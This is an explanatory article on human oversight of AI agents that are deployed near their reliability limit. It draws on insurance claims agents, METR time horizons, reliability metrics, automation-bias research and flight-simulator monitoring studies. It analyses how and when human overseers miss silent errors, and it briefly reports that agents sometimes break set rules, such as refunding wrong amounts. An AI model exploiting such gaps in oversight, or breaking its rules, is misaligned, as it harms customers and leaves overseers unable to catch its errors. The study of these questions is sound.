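# Human oversight of AI products released at the limit of their reliability

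## What it means to release an AI product at the limit of its reliability

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having a person check what an AI product does and correct its mistakes before they cause harm. Companies rely on it most for products that usually but not always do a task correctly, such as systems that write code, read scans or settle small insurance claims. The company releases the product because it is useful, and assigns a person to catch its mistakes. Psychologists and engineers were studying whether people catch such mistakes in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed.

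Insurance claims are a good example. After a natural disaster in Australia, many customers of the insurer Allianz claim for spoiled food. The company handles these claims with Project Nemo. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes it as a set of seven AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps and act through software tools. One agent checks whether the policy covers the loss and another looks for fraud. In the last steps, according to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, an agent works out the settlement, another summarizes what all the agents decided and why, and a claims professional reads that summary and makes the final decision on payment. The agents take less than five minutes. Claims under 500 Australian dollars used to take about seven days and now take less than one, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For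 Trust*.

Suppose a system like this gets 19 claims in 20 right (an invented figure, not Allianz's). An approver who goes through 200 claims in a day will then see about ten wrong ones, with nothing to mark them. If an agent misread an exclusion in the policy, for example, its summary will be as tidy as those for the correct decisions. The approver will find the mistake only by opening the policy itself, but doing so will change nothing on about 190 of the 200 claims.

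### Reliability, silent errors and calibrated trust

*Reliability* here means the share of cases in which a product does a given task correctly. The imaginary claims agent has a reliability of 95% and so an *error rate* of 5%. Both numbers depend on the task as well as the product, since the same agent might do very well on claims for spoiled food and badly on a burst pipe that involves three policies. The *reliability limit* is the hardest or longest task that a product still gets right often enough for someone to offer it. The required success rate is a choice. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, often uses 50%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, met that bar on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Hardly anyone would buy a claims agent that is wrong half the time, and with a bar of 95%,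 the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 falls at shorter tasks.

A single percentage also hides details that matter a great deal to the people checking an agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to define reliability more broadly. Its definition covers whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are. The paper's measure of consistent outcomes takes the agent's success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. Over many runs, an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task scores 0.81, while one that always succeeds on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other five scores 1. Both have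 an average accuracy of 95%, but the second is far easier to work with because people can learn which five tasks it fails. In the paper's tests of 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy climbed but reliability in this broader sense improved only a little.

The *overseer* is the person whose job is to notice and correct the product's errors. This may be a professional reviewer, a driver or a clinician. With coding agents, it is very often the user who asked for the work.

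*Silent errors*, wrong outputs that look finished and trigger no alarm or failed test, make the overseer's job hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes planted a defect. Participants readily spotted the defect when it made the checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and stayed confident. It is not clear that experience helps. According to work reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, which is false when the code contains a silent error.

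*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the product is in the situation at hand. The usual form of the idea comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow from it. Trust above what the machine can do is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They add two refinements that matter for products near their limit. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and *specificity* is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine.

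The claims agent could, for example, be right on 99% of simple claims, which make up four fifths of the work, and on 79% of complicated ones. Its overall accuracy would still be 95%, but 42 of every 50 errors would be on complicated claims. An approver who believes the agent is right 95% of the time would be correct about the average, but would trust it too much on complicated claims and probably waste effort on simple ones.

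### Why products end up at the limit

A company does not have to sell a product near its reliability limit. An insurer could keep its agent on spoiled-food claims and let each new model make it more accurate. But companies have a commercial reason to take on longer or harder tasks, which save more labour when the product gets them right. A better model can make fewer errors on the old task or a similar number on a bigger one, and a product that does the bigger task is easier to sell. This explanation is partly conjecture, since vendors do not publish how they choose their tasks, but it fits fairly well with how they describe and extend their products.

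Allianz describes Project Nemo as a blueprint for wider use. In January 2026 it announced that it was developing agents with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for work including motor and health claims, with employees taking over sensitive or very complex cases. Other vendors start with difficult claims. In September 2026 CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, as reported in Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026).

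The tasks given to coding agents have visibly grown. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this meant that nobody could start a large task and walk away. So in March 2026 the company introduced a mode in which an automated check makes those decisions. By August it was making that mode the default on most of its plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a way to leave newer models "running for hours on large tasks". Writing for the same company, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic also argues that the automated check is safer than a person clicking through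 prompts. Whether or not that is true, longer tasks have changed the overseer's job from approving steps to judging the final result.

Users also push AI products toward the limit of their reliability. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came not only from improvements to the tool but also from people giving it bigger jobs as they got used to it. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

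The best evidence against the idea comes from the same data, in which the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." The company acknowledges that its comparison with METR's five hours is loose, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent runs. Still, most everyday use of this product seems to fall well within its limit, though the most ambitious users and the newest features reach it.

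This pattern is already familiar in research on hospital safety. *Going Solid* (Cook, 2005) quotes Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", which says that every system always operates at its capacity, so people soon use up any improvement by asking more of the system. The overhang is hard to reconcile with "always", but it is sensible to plan for the law as a tendency. Whoever sets up a human check for today's task should expect a harder task next year.

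### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for what can go wrong between people and automation dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms, including *use*, *misuse* and *disuse*. *Use* is a person's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little, often because of false alarms. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

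*Abuse* differs from misuse and disuse because designers and managers commit it, not the overseer. Designers do so when they automate whatever they can, and managers when they install the result, without due regard for how this affects the people who have to work with it. Those people are left with whatever was not automated. An insurer that automates the whole claim and gives its approver 200 summaries a day may well find that the approver accepts them with little scrutiny. The approver's part in that is misuse, but somebody else designed the job. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. So when a human check fails, it is often better to look for the cause first in how the job was designed than in the person doing it.

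Misuse covers two failures that are easily confused. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and missing failures as a result. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave none, when other evidence was available. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite knowing enough to reject it. In insurance, a complacent approver pays a claim without opening the policy, while one with automation bias reads the exclusion and pays anyway because the AI's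 summary recommended it. Requiring approvers to read the policy therefore helps with complacency but not with automation bias.

Real cases often involve both complacency and bias. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention the lawyers who filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers followed wrong output, which is bias, and had evidently not looked the cases up, which is complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

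Whether someone is complacent depends on how much checking the system warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers generally call people complacent when they monitor a system less than some normative rate and performance suffers as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only from a missed failure. Others object that this defines the behaviour by the outcome it is supposed to explain, and would instead compare a person's checking with an optimal rate. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice. An approver who skims claims for 40 dollars and reads those for 40,000 may be using their attention very well, while one who reads nothing may go a month without approving a bad payment through luck.

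### The claim that the middle is the most dangerous

Much of the worry about products at the limit of their reliability comes from the idea that they may win more trust than they deserve. They fall between products that fail often, which keep people alert, and products that almost never fail, which need little checking. Early experience can add to that trust. If errors fall at random, more than a third of the approvers who start work with a 95% reliable agent will see no error in their first twenty claims, and about one in eight will see none in their first forty. A regular AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described what tends to come next: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

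Warnings about partly reliable automation go back decades. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described related problems in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that automation had an "intermediate level of intelligence", enough to take over from people under normal conditions but too little to handle every abnormal one. He cited a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew until it no longer could, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) summarized his earlier argument by saying that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there", because supervisors would become complacent. The mathematician John D. Cook made a similar argument in *The valley of medium reliability*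 (2018). He writes that satellite navigation used to make useful suggestions that nobody would trust blindly, then improved a little and became dangerous because people trusted it when they should not have, and is now good enough to be less dangerous. He compares this to flood risk, where homeowners on a flood plain buy insurance and those on a mountain do not need it, so the people most at risk live in between. Cook expected AI to go through the same stages.

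In 1989 Norman mainly blamed the lack of feedback from the machine. A human co-pilot who had to keep correcting the steering would have said something. Better feedback could fix that problem at any level of reliability. Later versions of the argument attribute the problem to the effect of a run of success on people, which better feedback may not fix.

It is still a hypothesis that people let more errors through with a moderately reliable product than with a less reliable one. A product makes fewer errors as it improves, so this happens only if people's attention falls faster than the errors do. If wrong outputs drop from one in five to one in twenty, the share that people miss has to more than quadruple before more get through. That is a large increase, but it could happen. Flight-simulator experiments and partly automated driving offer evidence on this, whereas satellite navigation and flood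 insurance are only illustrations. Another version of the hypothesis is that the errors people miss become rarer but more serious, which counting errors would not test.

Fading attention does not fully explain how people supervise coding agents. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve individual steps less often than newer users but interrupt more, on about 9% of the agent's turns compared with about 5%. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction, and the next most common was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rates also don't measure how many silent errors those users let through.

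Someone still has to decide whether to release the claims agent with one approver reviewing its work. That person needs an estimate of how often the agent is wrong before anyone checks, and on which claims. They also need to forecast whether, in the third month and after thousands of good summaries, the approver will still open the policies, open them but defer to the summary anyway, or quietly go back to settling claims by hand. Such forecasts are often wrong, so they also need to measure how many of the agent's errors the approver catches. With those numbers, they can choose which claims to give the agent and how much to let it do alone, then design the review, including how many claims one person sees in a day and how much effort it takes to say no.

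## Estimating how often the product fails and how many failures get through

The closest thing to a published reliability limit is METR's *time horizon*. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. A model given tasks at its 50% horizon therefore fails about half the time.

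METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it hires professionals to do the same work and uses the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times as the human time. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

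METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and in November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The best models of March 2025 had horizons of about an hour. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

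Horizons shrink quickly when the required success rate goes up. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from that year, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending GPT-5's curve to 95% success gives a horizon of under four minutes. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If GPT-5's ratio between those two horizons also held for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, that model would reach 80% on tasks of about five hours. This is a rough guess, and a product that is wrong one time in five is still poorly suited to settling claims.

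Relying on that last figure would be unwise. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. So a company that limits its agent to five-minute tasks instead of half-hour ones may gain little reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

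Even the 50% figures are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if these times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's work is therefore better evidence of how fast the reliability limit is moving than of where it lies for any one product.

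### From a benchmark to a particular job

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, unlike most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result, as an overseer usually has to, instead of relying on an automatic score.

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish tasks that its own researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working without help finished 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If these tasks were like METR's, a model with a horizon near 27 hours would succeed on most of them. The improvement is hard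 to interpret because the mix of tasks changed over the period. The models got better, but the researchers may also have learnt which tasks to hand over.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports disagreement about what the gap between benchmarks and real work means. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that, at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those multiples depend on how he converts a general index of AI ability into time horizons. Some of the researchers' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller, though it is unlikely to vanish. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2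 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work and that none met its standard for an employee.

Success rates vary widely by task, even within one workplace. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). An overall average would mislead reviewers of either kind of work.

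A company therefore has to estimate the error rate on its own cases. For the claims agent, an expert could take 200 decisions at random, before any approver reviews them, and decide each claim from the policy without seeing the agent's summary. If ten of the agent's decisions are wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The company also has to repeat the audit now and then, since a new model or a new kind of claim can change the rate.

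### How errors add up over a long task

Long tasks fail more often partly because they have more steps that can go wrong. If a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that it gets every step right is *r*ⁿ. At 99% per step, that chance is about 82% for 20 steps (0.99²⁰) and about half for 69. To get all 20 steps right 95% of the time, the agent can make a mistake on only about one step in 390. A chain of seven agents like Project Nemo's, each right 99% of the time, would get about 93% of claims right.

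This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that any wrong step spoils the result. Neither is quite true of real agents, which sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its wrong ones, it effectively gets 99.5% right, which raises its success over 20 steps from 82% to 90%.

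Errors also cluster. Suppose one task in ten is confusing, and the agent gets 90% of the steps right on those tasks and every step right on the others. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now gets 91% of tasks completely right. Its failures are worse, though, because most of the failed tasks contain more than one wrong step.

METR's results show similar bunching. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, the model would succeed in all six on only one task in 64. So a large part of the failure near the horizon comes from particular tasks that the model cannot do, and an overseer who can recognize those tasks knows which outputs to check.

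Errors that come in clusters can also catch an overseer unprepared. An agent that misreads one exclusion may get every claim under that policy wrong after a storm. An error rate of 5% over a year could then mean months with hardly any errors and one week with a great many. Automatic checks are also weaker when the checkers make the same mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4%, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors, and then the second copy won't catch anything the first missed.

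### Why predictable failures are easier to oversee

Rabanser and colleagues break reliability down into twelve metrics under four headings.

| Dimension | Metrics | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Whether repeated runs give the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt | Whether the agent keeps its success rate when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
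| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it is right; the Brier score combines the two |
| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how bad the violations are |

The February 2026 version of the paper covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The newest included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and changes to bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools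 fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their own work, puts outcome consistency at between 30% and 75%. A score of 100% would mean that an agent always gets the same result when it repeats a task. Most models handled crashed servers and timeouts well, but did substantially worse when someone reworded the instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do a task.

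Predictability was the weakest of the four. On one benchmark, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Calibration had improved in recent models, but this ability to separate right from wrong answers, called discrimination, had generally improved on τ-bench and mostly worsened on GAIA. All these models are about a year old or more, and their successors may do better. But a buyer shouldn't assume so from a higher accuracy score, because accuracy rose much faster than reliability in these tests.

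For an overseer with limited time, being able to predict where errors will fall probably matters most. The claims agent, for example, makes 50 errors per 1,000 claims, 42 of them on the complicated fifth. An approver with time to check 200 of those claims will come across about 10 errors by picking at random, and 42 by picking the complicated claims. The agent's accuracy and the approver's time are the same in both cases.

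A confidence score can do the same job when nobody knows in advance which cases are difficult, but only if it discriminates between right and wrong answers. The paper measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. A well-calibrated score can still fail to discriminate. For example, an agent that is right on 95% of claims and reports 95% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the approver decide which claims to open.

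A reasonable objection is that unpredictable failures stop mattering once they are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept that in principle, but think an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They point out that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, though this is a guess. A company that has assigned a person to catch errors is presumably well short of such accuracy, so for now it matters where the errors fall.

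### How many errors get through

Once a company has an estimate of the error rate *p*, it needs the catch rate *q*, the share of those errors that the overseer notices and corrects. An error gets through if the product makes it and the overseer misses it. The share of outputs still wrong after checking, the *residual error rate*, is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*).

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, build their model of human checking on the same formula, which they write as a final accuracy of 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). Here is what it gives for three products that each produce 1,000 outputs a day:

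| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 5% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If a company replaced the first product with the second, the error rate would halve, but customers would receive the same number of wrong outputs. The fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20% is invented, but some fall is plausible. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has modelled how people put in less effort as AI gets better, and programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed defects that no test exposed.

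The table also shows why the number of corrections reviewers make is a poor measure of a product's quality. That number reflects *p* × *q*, so it depends on both how often the product is wrong and how well people check it. In the example, corrections drop from 60 a day to 10 because the product's failure rate halves and the share of failures that reviewers catch falls by two-thirds. A manager who watched only the correction log might conclude that the product had become six times better. Measuring the failure rate and the catch rate separately takes an independent audit of outputs from before the review.

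The formula leaves out one thing, which is that overseers sometimes change a correct output into a wrong one. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct outputs, the residual error rate becomes

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Even a small *f* matters when the product is mostly right. With an error rate of 5%, a catch rate of 20% and an *f* of 1%, the overseer fixes 10 outputs in 1,000 and spoils nine or ten correct ones, so checking barely reduces the number of errors. If the error rate is 2% and *f* is still 1%, the overseer has to catch about half of the errors to fix as many outputs as they spoil.

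### When the more reliable product is better whatever people do

Suppose a company is thinking of replacing one product with a more reliable one, and worries that people will stop checking. Call the old product's error and catch rates *p*₁ and *q*₁, and the new one's *p*₂ and *q*₂. The old product lets through *p*₁(1 − *q*₁) and the new one *p*₂(1 − *q*₂). The catch rate cannot fall below zero, so the new product can never let through more than *p*₂. It follows that the new product is better, however badly people check it, if

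*p*₂ < *p*₁(1 − *q*₁).

If the old product has an error rate of 10% and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 4% of its outputs still contain errors after review, so the threshold is 4%. A new product with an error rate of 3% would let fewer errors through even if no one reviewed its output.

Above the threshold, the new product lets through fewer errors only if its catch rate, *q*₂, is greater than 1 − *p*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*p*₂. The catch rate must be above 50% if the new error rate is 8%, and above 20% if it is 5%. This limits the idea that a moderately reliable product is the most dangerous kind. In this example, an improved product can let through more errors than the old one only if its error rate is between 4% and 10%. Whoever is making the decision can then ask whether the catch rate is likely to fall below the required level.

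An audit has to be quite large to show that a product's error rate is below the 4% threshold. If an expert finds four errors in 200 outputs, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Finding 20 errors in 1,000 outputs gives the same estimate with a range of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which is entirely below the threshold.

The rule counts errors and treats them all as equally bad. Suppose each of the new product's remaining errors costs three times as much as one of the old product's. With an error rate of 2% and no checking, its 20 errors do as much harm as 60 of the old kind, compared with the 40 that used to get through. The new product is now worse. To allow for this, multiply each side of the rule by the average harm of an error, *h*₁ for the old product and *h*₂ for the new one:

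*p*₂*h*₂ < *p*₁(1 − *q*₁)*h*₁.

If *h*₂ is three times *h*₁, the threshold drops from 4% to about 1.3%. The 2% product could then be the better choice only if its overseers caught more than a third of its errors.

Errors are likely to become more damaging as the product improves. Developers may fix the obvious failures first and leave the silent ones, which can do damage for longer before anyone notices. Companies also tend to give a better product bigger jobs. An insurer that trusted its new agent with claims of up to 1,500 dollars instead of 500 could easily triple the cost of a mistake, and might raise the error rate too. Higher volume can also increase the number of errors. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time and handles 2,500 claims a day makes 50 errors a day, more than the 40 that got through before.

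### What a check is worth

A check is useful only if the output is wrong and the overseer notices. If an error does harm *H*, the expected saving from one check is *p* × *q* × *H*, where *q* is now the chance that an overseer who does check an output will catch an error in it. The check is worth making if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong decision on a small claim costs 400 dollars, a check costs 5 dollars of the approver's time, and a check catches 60% of errors. Each check prevents an average of 24 dollars in losses if the error rate is 10%, and 12 dollars if it is 5%. At 2%, it prevents only 4.80 dollars, less than the check costs. The break-even error rate is *c*/(*qH*) = 5/(0.6 × 400), or about 2.1%. An approver who stops checking these claims when the error rate falls to 2% is therefore using time sensibly, not being complacent. If a mistake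 costs 40,000 dollars, the same check at a 2% error rate prevents an average of 480 dollars in losses, and skipping it would be a serious lapse.

This calculation changes when failures are predictable. If 84% of the errors are still in the complicated fifth of claims, an overall error rate of 2% means an error rate of 8.4% on complicated claims and 0.4% on simple ones. A check is worth about 20 dollars on a complicated claim and about one dollar on a simple one. Checking all 1,000 claims would lose the insurer 200 dollars a day, while checking only the 200 complicated ones would save it about 3,000 dollars.

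Checking is rarely all or nothing, of course. People can skim an output or study it, and the sensible amount of effort also falls as the product improves. Suppose that the most thorough check costs 25 dollars and catches every error, and that the catch rate rises in proportion to effort while the cost rises with its square, so half the effort costs a quarter as much. Yin and colleagues use curves of this shape in an illustration. A check with catch rate *q* then costs 25*q*² dollars and saves 400*pq* dollars on average. The difference is largest when *q* = 8*p*, which gives these results:

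| Error rate | Best catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 claims | Cost of checks and errors, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 | 24 dollars |
| 5% | 40% | 30 | 16 dollars |
| 2% | 16% | 17 | 7 dollars |

More errors get through at a 5% error rate than at 10%, even though the approver makes the best choice at each rate and the total cost keeps falling as the product improves. So the most errors can get through when the product is moderately reliable, even if nobody is careless. This peak depends on the assumed curves. If every minute of checking cost the same and caught a fixed share of the remaining errors, the best policy would let through the same number of errors at each error rate, until the rate was so low that checking was not worth starting. Either way, a rise in the number of errors that get through does not by itself prove that the overseers have become complacent.

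The approver does the work of checking, but the harm from a missed error often falls on someone else, such as the insurer or the customer. An approver who considers only their own effort and losses will therefore check too little. Paying approvers for results is a limited remedy, because Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

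*H* needs to be estimated as carefully as the error rate, because an average over ordinary mistakes can leave out the rare disaster. Suppose one error in 1,000 on those small claims exposes customers' medical records and costs a million dollars. This adds about 1,000 dollars to the average harm of an error and raises the value of a check at a 2% error rate from under 5 dollars to nearly 17, if the check also catches that kind of error. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average can hide a few very harmful failures.

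Checks also produce information, which the rule doesn't take into account. If the insurer stops checking simple claims because only 0.4% are wrong, it will have no way of noticing when a change in the policy wording raises the error rate to 10%. It should keep auditing a small random sample, even though most of those checks will cost more than they save.

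## Predicting when people stop watching

A catch rate depends first on whether the overseer is looking when the product goes wrong. An approver who has to sign off every claim at least sees every summary. Suppose the insurer lets the agent pay small claims by itself, and asks the approver to monitor the payments while settling difficult claims by hand. The approver no longer has to look at any particular payment. Pilots have worked in much this way since autopilots took over routine flying, so much of the evidence on how well people watch comes from flight simulators.

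### Watching gauges and flying at the same time

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once on one computer screen. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised four gauges whose pointers normally hovered around the middle. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved off centre. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and fixed it within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared.

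For some participants, the automation always handled 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%). For others it always handled nine (56.25%), and for the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Each person did four half-hour sessions. In the last 20 minutes of the fourth, the researchers switched the automation off.

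People using automation whose reliability alternated were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while the catch rate stayed low for people using automation with constant reliability. The difference was statistically significant in every ten-minute block except the first. When the automation shut down, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that when something always behaves the same way, people settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it.

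Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the constant group that had seven failures to catch in ten minutes did not catch a significantly larger share than the constant group that had two. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Merritt and colleagues describe another study in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

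If the catch rate really was the same at both levels, the more reliable automation was better. At a catch rate of 40%, for example, about four failures would get through every ten minutes at the lower level and about one at the higher. The alternating automation produced an average of 4.5 failures per ten minutes, and at a catch rate of 80%, 0.9 of those got through. The constant 87.5% automation produced only two, but if people caught fewer than 55% of them, more got through than with the alternating automation, even though the alternating automation was less reliable on average.

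The better-known account, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers two experiments with 40 people. The tasks and the alternating schedule match those of the 1992 report, and the two publications may well share participants, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmations. People with constant automation again caught substantially fewer failures, after about 20 minutes. In an important control condition, where watching the gauges was the only job, people caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

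In a 1997 experiment, the same three researchers moved the gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether their earlier position explained the poor monitoring. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that people still monitored poorly when reliability was constant at 87.5%, and well when it alternated.

### When failures are much rarer

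Hardly anyone would buy automation that misses one malfunction in eight. If the gauge automation had been 99% reliable, it would have left a person about one failure an hour to catch. To study products that reliable, researchers usually arrange a single failure and see who notices. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996) found that people were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than early.

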